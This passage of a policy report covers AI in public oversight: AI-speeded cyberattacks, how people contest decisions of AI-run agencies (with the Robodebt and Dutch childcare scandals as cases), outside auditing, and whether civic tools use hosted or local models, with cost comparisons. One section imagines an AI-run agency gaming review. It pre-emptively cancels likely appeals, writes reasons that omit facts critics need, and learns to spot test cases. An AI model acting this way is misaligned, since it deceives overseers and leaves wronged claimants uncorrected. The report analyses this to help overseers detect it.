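days. A council that updates every two weeks was safe from attackers who needed a month. If they need one day, it is exposed for 13. Its own practice hasn't become any worse, and the model behind the attack needn't be at the frontier, given that GLM-5.3 could already turn Firefox fixes into attacks before users had them. Installing updates automatically would remove most of the exposure, at the risk that a faulty one occasionally breaks something.

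The NCSC doesn't think good practice will be enough indefinitely. In an earlier assessment, it judged that keeping pace with frontier AI would almost certainly be critical to cyber resilience over the coming decade. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (December 2026) says that as frontier models progress, the risks change for all organizations. According to NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), defenders can't simply copy attackers. One reason is presumably that a failed attack costs the attacker a few cents, while a defensive agent that shuts down the wrong server can take a hospital's booking system offline.

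## What does it take to contest the decisions of an AI-run firm or agency?

Overseers have often coped with faster opponents by getting records, pooling cases or changing the rules, but people ran those opponents. An agency or insurer run mostly by AI might find ways around these remedies. The evidence consists of arguments about how such an institution would behave and two older scandals in which governments relied on much cruder software.

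### The argument for parity

Imagine a benefits agency whose AI decides claims, answers letters and prepares the files for appeals. The argument that its critics need an equally capable model runs as follows:

1. The AI decides thousands of claims while a charity reads one file, so critics see only a small part of what it does.
2. It can predict which claimants will appeal, and give way to them before a judge sees their cases.
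3. It writes the reasons and case notes that critics later rely on, and can leave out whatever would help them.
4. Once a watchdog finds a way to spot errors, the AI can learn what gives them away and change it within hours. Nobody has to intend this, because rewarding the AI for losing fewer appeals might be enough.
5. A weaker tool therefore misses more each time the agency upgrades, even if it worked well at first.

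Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, adds that companies currently rely on human thinking, so a clever person can sometimes outsmart one. He expects a citizen with a cheap model to lose to a corporation that runs the best model with as much computing power as it wants. The corporation's AIs can also share information with each other, while citizens' AIs serve people who want different things. Kulveit says the effect of unequal ability isn't clear, and that he had to scale back experiments on it for lack of funding.

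Some proposed remedies presuppose a need for parity. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, suggests giving everyone a competitive AI representative that advises them and acts for them. AI companies would have to let other firms retrain their models, perhaps through secure third parties, so those firms could compete to serve users faithfully. Companies would also release models more often, which would narrow the gap between citizens' representatives and the companies' internal systems. Greenblatt doubts that local or open models can keep up, and thinks forcing companies to publish their most capable models would be dangerous. The proposal is best read as a sketch, since he wrote the post in about an hour and a half and says these aren't the risks that worry him most.

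Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks that many problems of overseeing the state could be fixed if everyone had an AI representing their political interests. He doesn't say how capable these AIs would have to be.

One reply to Greenblatt argues that his representatives would arrive too late. While the user's skill matters, full-time legal teams will get more out of AI than a tired worker will, and by the time skill stops mattering, the worker may have no power left to defend. Another points out that powerful groups also fight one another, so citizens may find allies with strong models. Kulveit concludes that personal representatives would help a little, but that people also need something like a state that works to keep its citizens powerful.

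### What a better model can't supply

The opposing argument is that no model, however capable, can grant what a challenge requires. The challenger has to know that the decision exists, get the reasons and records behind it, and have standing, which is the legal right to bring the case. Someone else must have the power to reverse the decision.

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people. Only 400 learn that they can challenge the decision, and only half of those get their records. If those 200 people use a modest AI tool and win half of their cases, 100 decisions are corrected. If they used a frontier model and won 80%, 160 would be corrected. If all 1,000 people got notice and records, 500 would win with the modest tool. Neither tool would get any decision corrected if no tribunal could overturn the agency.

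This argument can be overstated, because a capable model may help with some of the missing steps. It could draft a request for records that is hard to refuse or, if it has access to hundreds of decisions, work out an unpublished rule by comparing them.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. Welfare payments there depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The scheme's software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a longer period, and compared the result with the fortnightly income the person had reported.

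Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while on benefits. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software wrongly finds A$13,000 of unreported income. She then has to explain the difference or face a debt. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, describes this as shifting the burden of proof onto recipients. Almost nobody on these payments who had income earned a completely stable amount, according to data described in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

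The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million, according to the judgment that approved the final settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026).

Government staff found the error before the scheme began. In 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, according to a summary of the later public inquiry released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. That same year, in a check that needed no AI, the department that would run the scheme compared averaged debts with ones its staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% differed.

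In March 2017 Terry Carney, of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that income averaging couldn't prove a debt. He told the department to recalculate using fortnightly salary records, which it had the power to obtain. He calls the question "a simple issue" in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level, so other claimants had no easy way to learn of it. The inquiry counted at least 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected averaging, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews had never read the key ruling.

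The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which handles complaints about federal agencies, began investigating the scheme in January 2017. It received incomplete and inconsistent information but didn't use its power to compel answers. The privacy regulator chose limited assessments over a formal investigation, so it couldn't compel records. The scheme ended only after people went to court. In Deanna Amato's case, the government accepted that averaging alone couldn't establish her debt. BTW Media notes that this was an agreed order, not a judgment on the whole scheme.

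The compensation is the clearest evidence that records matter. A class action settled in 2021 for about A$112 million. The inquiry, a royal commission that a new government set up in 2022, then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been reckless about it, and the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The lawyers needed the documents, time and money, which came from a commercial funder for part of the litigation, but they didn't need a better way to calculate anyone's income.

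Redress is unfinished. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia says it expects fixed payments to finish in March 2027 and individually assessed ones to start in mid-2028, more than 11 years after Carney's ruling. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 people registered for a share of the money. That is under a third of the people the scheme pursued, although not everyone it pursued was eligible.

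A small model could have explained the averaging error to every recipient and drafted their appeals. A charity that pooled its clients' rulings might also have spotted the pattern that the tribunal's secrecy hid. But a successful appeal cancelled only that recipient's debt, and the department kept pursuing the others.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office paid parents an allowance towards childcare. NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) blames thousands of false fraud accusations on an algorithm meant to find cheats. The algorithm helped choose whom to investigate, but officials' harsh treatment of parents was also part of the problem. ICONnect's *The Venice Commission and Transnational Constitutional Advice* describes demands for large sums over minor paperwork mistakes. Until October 2019, the highest administrative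 court accepted an all-or-nothing reading of the law, under which a parent who received €10,000 but paid €100 too little of their own contribution could owe the full €10,000.

People could see that this was out of proportion without advanced analysis. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, noticed that many parents who used the same childminding agency had lost their allowances at once. Journalists and members of parliament pursued the story for years, and NL Times' *Childcare allowance* credits one of them, Renske Leijten, with exposing it. Inside the tax office, a legal adviser named Sandra Palmen wrote in a 2017 memo that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Her superiors didn't follow the advice, and the memo did not become public until 2020. Parents who asked for their files got pages that officials had largely blacked out.

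The scandal brought down the government, as Verfassungsblog (2021) recounts. The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional experts, called the failures serious and systemic but concluded that the rule of law had eventually worked (Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021)). People repaying false debts had to wait a long time for that.

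Palmen, now the minister responsible for redress, told parliament in a July letter that more than 20,000 parents have applied for additional damages and that the original route would have needed another 10 to 20 years to deal with them (Dutch Ministry of Finance, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). The government aims to finish paying compensation by the end of 2027. A court found in June that fines for late decisions no longer worked as an incentive, so even a legal power to punish delay did little when the system couldn't handle the number of cases.

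Poor records now also cause disputes over whether people were wrongly compensated. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports claims that the ministry paid at least 20,000 people who weren't victims. Palmen rejects this. She writes in a letter that the mailing records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent replied. She says the only way to find out would be to repeat every assessment, including the parent's own account, which she refuses to do. A frontier model couldn't recover the replies, because nobody kept them.

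### If the agency could adapt

Both scandals support the view that access matters more than capability, but they are a biased sample. People are more likely to uncover an error they can disprove with a payslip than one in a complicated model. Neither agency had software that could argue with its critics or learn from them. Both also employed people who objected in writing, as an AI-run agency might not, and the Australian inquiry relied heavily on their emails and testimony.

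If Robodebt's software could have written each person a convincing explanation, with the right employer and dates, some people would have given up sooner. The woman in the example could still have disproved the debt with her payslips. A Dutch parent given a similar explanation might have had more trouble, because deciding whether an official overreacted to a small irregularity takes judgement.

Optimizing against review is more worrying. Suppose an agency sends out 100,000 debt notices, all wrong, and 2,000 of the recipients would appeal. Its AI cancels the debts of the 10,000 people it predicts are most likely to appeal, including 1,600 of those 2,000. Appeals fall by 80%, but 90,000 people are still being charged money they don't owe. An overseer who counted appeals would think the agency had improved, while one who checked a random sample of 100 remaining debts would find that all of them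 were wrong.

Australian officials did something similar without AI. In a 2018 case, they dropped an appeal after an internal note pointed out that it would bring the question of legality into the open. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing rulings that involve significant legal conclusions, which would make this tactic much less useful.

A rule can also reduce the advantage of speed. The commission recommended that the agency generally stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it. An agency that issues a debt in a second would then have to wait to collect it, even if the reviewer takes a month. This matters because later payments can't reverse some of the harm, such as the many documented deaths connected to Robodebts that Beach refers to.

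### What auditors can learn from outside

An auditor who can't see inside a system can still send it test cases. Two applications that differ only in the applicant's nationality should get the same result, and if such pairs often don't, the auditor has good evidence of discrimination. Showing that a system is safe is much harder. If 1,000 test cases produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. Across 433,000 people, that would be about 1,300 errors.

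Outside tests also don't show which data the system uses, or whether the agency runs the version the auditor tested. The Dutch algorithm treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Parents could suspect this, but the data protection authority had to investigate to establish it. Anyone with a Robodebt letter and payslips could find the averaging error, but only internal documents revealed the 2014 comparison and what officials knew.

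A system may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests because their software detected the test and turned the pollution controls fully on. In 2014 researchers from West Virginia University measured exhaust on the road, where the software did not detect a test, and found nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the US limit. For the same reason, an auditor of an AI-run agency should check real decisions as well as invented test cases.

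### What overseers can demand, and which models they have

Overseers' legal powers vary a lot. Australia's Ombudsman could already compel documents and enter an agency's premises during Robodebt, but the agency had no duty to provide the facilities that an auditor-general can demand. The royal commission recommended closing that gap, publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and giving a body the power to audit them. The government accepted the recommendations, some only in principle. BTW Media reports that the new framework for automated decisions was still unfinished in March 2026.

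European regulators have broader legal powers. Under EU privacy law, data protection authorities can enter premises and demand any information they need for an investigation. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets authorities see the documentation and training data of high-risk systems, and their source code if other checks prove insufficient. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can compel documents from companies, and GAO has a legal right to federal agencies' records. The Australian case shows that a regulator may have such powers and not use them.

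Some governments and legislatures also have access to frontier models. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to US federal agencies for $1, and Anthropic's offer included Congress. The UK's AISI tests the newest models before or soon after release. But there seems to be no public count of how many regulators have a tool that investigators may use on confidential tax files, rather than just a chatbot for office work. Access can also depend on another country's decisions. A Dutch or Australian regulator that relied on Anthropic's strongest models could have lost access to them under the US order of June 2026.

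### Where capability may still decide the outcome

A company that has to disclose its records can hand over so many that nobody finds the important ones. AI can now read them all cheaply. At the prices AISI paid in mid-2026, reading 10 million documents of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $120 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $8,500 with Claude Opus 4.6. Connecting the documents is harder, because each may not look suspicious on its own. In February 2015, for example, a brief to Australian ministers said that the Robodebt proposal would need new legislation. By March, the proposal for cabinet said that it wouldn't, and that the way of assessing income wouldn't change.

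A small model given those two documents would probably notice the contradiction. But 5,000 documents contain about 12.5 million possible pairs, and someone has to guess which ones to compare. A frontier model may be much better at choosing them, since cheaper models tend to fall further behind on long tasks. That evidence is indirect, because it comes mostly from software and cybersecurity. A better test would be to plant contradictions in a large set of realistic records and count how many each model finds.

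The other likely case is that an agency complies in form only. Dutch officials now treat stopping an allowance without an individual assessment as one sign of bias. An AI-run agency could avoid this sign by deciding first and then writing an individual assessment for every parent. The evidence that overseers would need a frontier model to expose this is even weaker, and comes mainly from experiments in which weak models accepted persuasive but wrong answers.

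An auditor with access to the system can run a simpler check. Suppose the agency refuses a claim and gives a missing receipt as the reason. The auditor adds the receipt and runs the claim again. If the system now refuses it for a different reason, and does the same in hundreds of other cases, the stated reasons probably aren't the real ones. An ordinary program can repeat this test thousands of times. The auditor may need a stronger model if the agency's AI learns to recognize the altered claims, because they would then have to look real.

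## Should a civic tool use a frontier model or a smaller one its operators control?

An auditor of an AI-run agency may sometimes need a frontier model, but most civic tools do ordinary work, such as answering questions and drafting letters. Their operators can rent a frontier model, rent a cheaper hosted one, or run an open-weight model on machines they control.

A frontier model may give more accurate answers, and any hosted model needs fewer technical staff. But an organization that runs its own model can keep clients' files on the premises and decide for itself when to change the model. (Some organizations also care about a provider's usage rules or political slant, or about which country an open model comes from.)

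### A Portuguese assistant rebuilt on local machines

In January 2025 the Portuguese government opened an AI assistant that helps people use more than 2,300 public services listed on its portal, gov.pt. A large technology company provides it. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services Are Viable and Affordable*, published in March 2026, describes how researchers at the University of Lisbon worked with the agency responsible for the portal to build a competitor from open-weight models.

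The researchers copied the portal's pages and indexed them by paragraph. When someone asks a question, the software finds up to ten relevant titles, and the model uses them to decide whether the question is about public services. If it is, the software gives the model up to three documents to answer from. If not, the tool suggests rephrasing the question.

The researchers wrote 146 questions, including 21 that the tool should decline to answer, and made a longer, chattier version of each. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the answers from 0 to 5 by how closely they matched a reference answer, usually a passage from the portal. The Gervásio models in the table are versions of Llama with extra training in Portuguese.

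| System | Direct questions | Longer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with retrieval | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| Commercial gov.pt assistant | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Qwen 32B | 3.31 | 3.10 |
| Mistral 24B | 3.25 | 3.24 |
| Gervásio 8B with retrieval | 2.84 | 2.70 |
| Gervásio 8B | 2.56 | 2.48 |

The best local system matched the commercial one, but it has 70 billion parameters, more than twice the usual limit for a small model. The 8-billion-parameter version did much worse, even with retrieval. The judge may also have favoured Gervásio 70B because the researchers made that model from Llama 3.3 70B.

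The researchers didn't test the 24B and 32B models with retrieval, although many charities would probably choose a model of about that size. Retrieval raised the scores on direct questions by 0.6 for the 70B model and 0.3 for the 8B one. A similar gain would have given Qwen 32B a score between 3.6 and 3.9. Newer models of the same size may well do better.

Gervásio 70B with retrieval scored zero on 6% of the questions it should have answered, because it wrongly classified them as outside its scope. It also failed to identify 14% of the questions that were outside its scope. A wrong refusal does less harm than false advice, but someone who doesn't think to rephrase the question may give up.

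Serving many people at once took a lot of hardware. When 100 people used the 70B model simultaneously on ten graphics cards, 95% of them got 100 tokens, or about 75 words, within 30 seconds. With 500 people, this took up to 89 seconds. The 8B model took only 1.5 seconds with 100 people and 15 seconds with 500. At 79 cents an hour each, the lowest rate in Thunder Compute's *NVIDIA L40 Pricing*, ten such cards cost about $69,000 a year, which a national government can easily afford but most tenants' unions can't.

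### Two public services that use Claude

The British government chose hosted models for GOV.UK Chat. The Government Digital Service's *Pilot technical architecture* specified OpenAI's models for writing answers, and the team later moved to Anthropic's Claude. In *Electronic Government*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Lloyd (2025) says the team chooses models based on performance, security, data protection, cost and fit with government standards. Civil servants built the rest of the tool, which presumably made it easier to change suppliers.

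Operators can use a hosted model without relying on an ordinary chatbot account. According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record from October 2025, the tool used Claude Sonnet 4 in a private part of Amazon's cloud that only people with access to the government's account could reach. The tool rejects questions containing phone numbers, email addresses or card numbers. It stores the other questions and their answers for 12 months, so the government also needs to protect its own database.

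Code for America, a nonprofit that builds technology for public services, is also piloting a tool that uses Claude to help caseworkers who handle SNAP food assistance. GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026) describes how a caseworker might ask how a change in income affects a client's benefits. The tool answers from federal regulations and state manuals, cites its sources and suggests next steps. The caseworker still decides whether the client is eligible.

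A strong hosted model suits a tool that answers caseworkers' questions about SNAP rules, because the rules are complicated and a caseworker can ask about them without naming the client. But Code for America and Anthropic also plan tools that review eligibility documents and draft messages to recipients. Those tools would have to process payslips and addresses, so where the model runs and who can read its records would matter much more.

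### Switzerland's open model

Apertus is a Swiss model from two public universities and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. Its developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. One of the project's leaders says Apertus isn't meant to compete with private companies' frontier models (CSCS, 2026). The latest version, Apertus 1.5, came out in July in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

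The canton of Ticino is introducing a small model, Apertus 8B, to translate confidential documents on graphics cards in its own data centre. Staff may use online translators such as DeepL, but they sometimes have to remove personal details by hand first. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* reports that the original 8B model scored 90% on a translation benchmark and the 70B version 92%. Extra training on translation raised the 8B model's score to 94%. These figures come from Artificialy, the company that built the tool, and translation is narrower than benefits advice, but they show that a small model trained for one job can beat a larger general one at it. Artificialy previously used a different model, Mixtral, in the same software, so the canton could change models without replacing the whole tool.

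Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs Apertus locally to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians whose actions contradict their earlier statements. A journalist can check each result against the transcript, so the model doesn't have to be right every time.

### What a service with 900 users a day would pay

AskCI, a chatbot that answers questions about public services in Ireland, averages 900 users a day, according to the Citizens Information Board's *AskCI recognised at Better Public Services Awards 2026* (2026). If each user of such a service asks three questions and each question takes 5,000 tokens, the service needs 13.5 million tokens a day. This example assumes the model reads 4,500 of the tokens for each question, mostly retrieved documents, and writes the other 500.

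The service could instead rent a server with one 48-gigabyte graphics card, enough for a model with about 30 billion parameters. Thunder Compute lists Amazon's price as $1.86 an hour, or about $45 a day. Someone also has to maintain the server, and a fifth of the time of an engineer paid $100,000 a year adds $55 a day.

If the server costs *F* a day in total and a hosted model costs *c* per question, the server becomes cheaper when the number of daily users exceeds

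$$\frac{F}{3c}$$

The table uses autumn 2026 prices from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Pricing* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Hosted model | Price per million tokens, read / written | Cost per day, 900 users | Daily users at which the server is cheaper | The same, with staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $1.89 | 21,300 | 47,300 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $18.90 | 2,130 | 4,730 |
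| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $37.80 | 1,060 | 2,370 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $151.20 | 270 | 590 |

At 900 users, the server costs less than the frontier model even with staff time, but it runs a much weaker model, so it is fairer to compare it with the cheap hosted models. The server may never cost less than Luna. A language model does about two calculations per parameter for each token, so a 30-billion-parameter model on this card can process at most about 12,000 tokens a second. Even without staff costs, the card would have to run at 30% of that limit day and night to match Luna's price, which is hard for a service used mostly in the daytime.

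Buying a server is cheaper than renting one long-term. A $15,000 server that lasts four years and uses $3 of electricity a day would cost about $13 a day, or $68 with staff time. At that price, it would become cheaper than Haiku at about 3,200 users a day and Luna at about 32,000, if one card could handle that many. Most of the $68 pays for the engineer's time, so cheaper hardware wouldn't change the result much.

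The frontier model's cost is the least certain. If Fable 5.2 wrote another 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the daily cost would rise from $151 to $367. But if 2,000 of the tokens it reads are the same instructions every time, storing them for reuse at a discount would save about $42 a day, before a small storage charge.

Prices can also rise or fall. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than Fable 5.1, while SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year rental prices for the H100, a more powerful graphics card, rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. An organization that rents a server to avoid a provider's price increases may therefore see its rent go up instead. For a service the size of AskCI, confidentiality and control are better reasons than saving money to run the model itself.

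### When a provider changes or withdraws a model

Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 from its own platforms on 15 June 2026, about 13 months after releasing it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises customers at least 60 days' notice, although Amazon sets its own retirement dates. Two months is enough time for an organization to run an existing test on a replacement model, but probably not enough to write the test as well.

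Governments can force much quicker changes. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Nextgov/FCW's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026) reports that the State Department switched its internal chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose training data ended 13 months before Claude's. Staff who had built their own tools on Claude had until 6 March to move them.

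The US order of June 2026 affected even people it wasn't aimed at. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Fable 5 for everyone on 12 June and restored access on 1 July. A tenant with two weeks to answer an eviction notice could have missed the deadline while waiting for access to return. But the order covered only Anthropic's two newest models, so a service that had tested an older one could have switched to it.

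Smaller changes can break a tool too. In October 2026 Anthropic removed the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are, from the newest version of its programming interface. Software that still sends the setting to that version gets an error. OpenAI has closed its custom training service to new users, so anyone who wants to copy Ticino's approach has more reason to use an open-weight model.

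A downloaded model avoids these problems and helps with complaints. If a claimant disputes advice from a year ago, the organization can run the same model on the same documents and investigate what went wrong, provided it kept both. The organization still has to update the documents when the law changes and fix security flaws in the software around the model.

### Using both kinds of model

A service can use a local model for routine questions and client files, and pay for a frontier model only for hard cases. If Fable 5.2 handled a tenth of the questions in the AskCI example, it would cost about $15 a day. The rented server would bring the total to $60 before staff time, compared with $151 for using Fable on everything. Replacing the server with Luna would cut the total to $17, so a service that keeps the server pays an extra $43 a day for confidentiality and control over the routine model.

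The software has to identify which questions are hard enough to send to the frontier model. Suppose the local model gets 80% of questions right, and the frontier model gets those right plus three-quarters of the rest, for 95% in total. If the software sends the frontier model a random tenth of the questions, overall accuracy rises to 81.5%. If it sends a tenth made up entirely of questions the local model would get wrong, accuracy rises to 87.5%. The Portuguese system's wrong refusals show that this kind of sorting can fail badly. A fixed rule, such as sending every question about an overpayment to the stronger model, may be more dependable than relying on the local model to identify the questions it can't answer.

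A mixed service also needs an interface that lets staff swap models, such as a small piece of software that translates requests from a standard format for whichever model is in use. GOV.UK Chat's team first used a similar Amazon interface, which works with many providers' models, but replaced it in July 2025. Government Digital Service's *Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic models* (2025) explains that some Claude features, including the discount for stored instructions, didn't work properly through the shared interface. Anthropic's own software fixed this, but it ties the tool more closely to one supplier.

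A standing set of test questions makes it safer to swap models. GOV.UK Chat's team keeps a collection of questions with ideal answers, and aims for every change to improve at least one of six criteria without making another worse. The team also monitors live answers and sends possible problems to people for review. For a smaller service, running 200 test questions through Fable 5.2 would cost about $11, and an adviser would need to mark the answers. A score of 90% on 200 questions has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so staff should also read the answers that got worse.

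### The case against mixed designs

The hardest cases are often the most confidential. Someone fleeing a violent partner with an uncertain immigration status may need the best advice available, but an adviser would be especially reluctant to send their file outside the organisation. GOV.UK Chat's filters can catch a phone number but wouldn't catch an identifying description such as "my husband, the only doctor in the village". An adviser could rewrite the legal question without the personal details, but that takes time and may remove a fact that changes the answer.

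Contracts reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, though eligible customers can arrange for it to keep none. A local server isn't necessarily safer, because a charity with one part-time technician may protect its files less well than Amazon does, particularly now that AI-assisted attacks are increasing.

Using two models also takes more upkeep, because each needs its own instructions and staff have to test both whenever the documents change. GOV.UK Chat depends on data scientists, software engineers and content designers, and few advice charities have even one of each. For many charities, one hosted model with a tested replacement will be more reliable than a combination that nobody has time to maintain.

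### A short procedure for choosing

1. Collect a few hundred real questions with good answers, and list the mistakes the tool must never make. WA Government's *Reference Architecture*, guidance from Western Australia, asks agencies to prepare a similar test plan before they commit to building or buying.
2. Give a cheap hosted model, a small open-weight model and a frontier model the same questions and documents. Reject any model that falls below the threshold.
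3. Decide which information may leave the premises. If client files have to stay and no local model passes the test, leave that work to people.
4. Compare the full cost of the remaining options, including staff time, at the number of users the service really has.
5. Test a fallback model and practise switching to it. Make sure clients can reach a person if both models fail.
6. Repeat the test whenever the model, the documents or the rules change, and agree in advance on the score that would make the organization switch.
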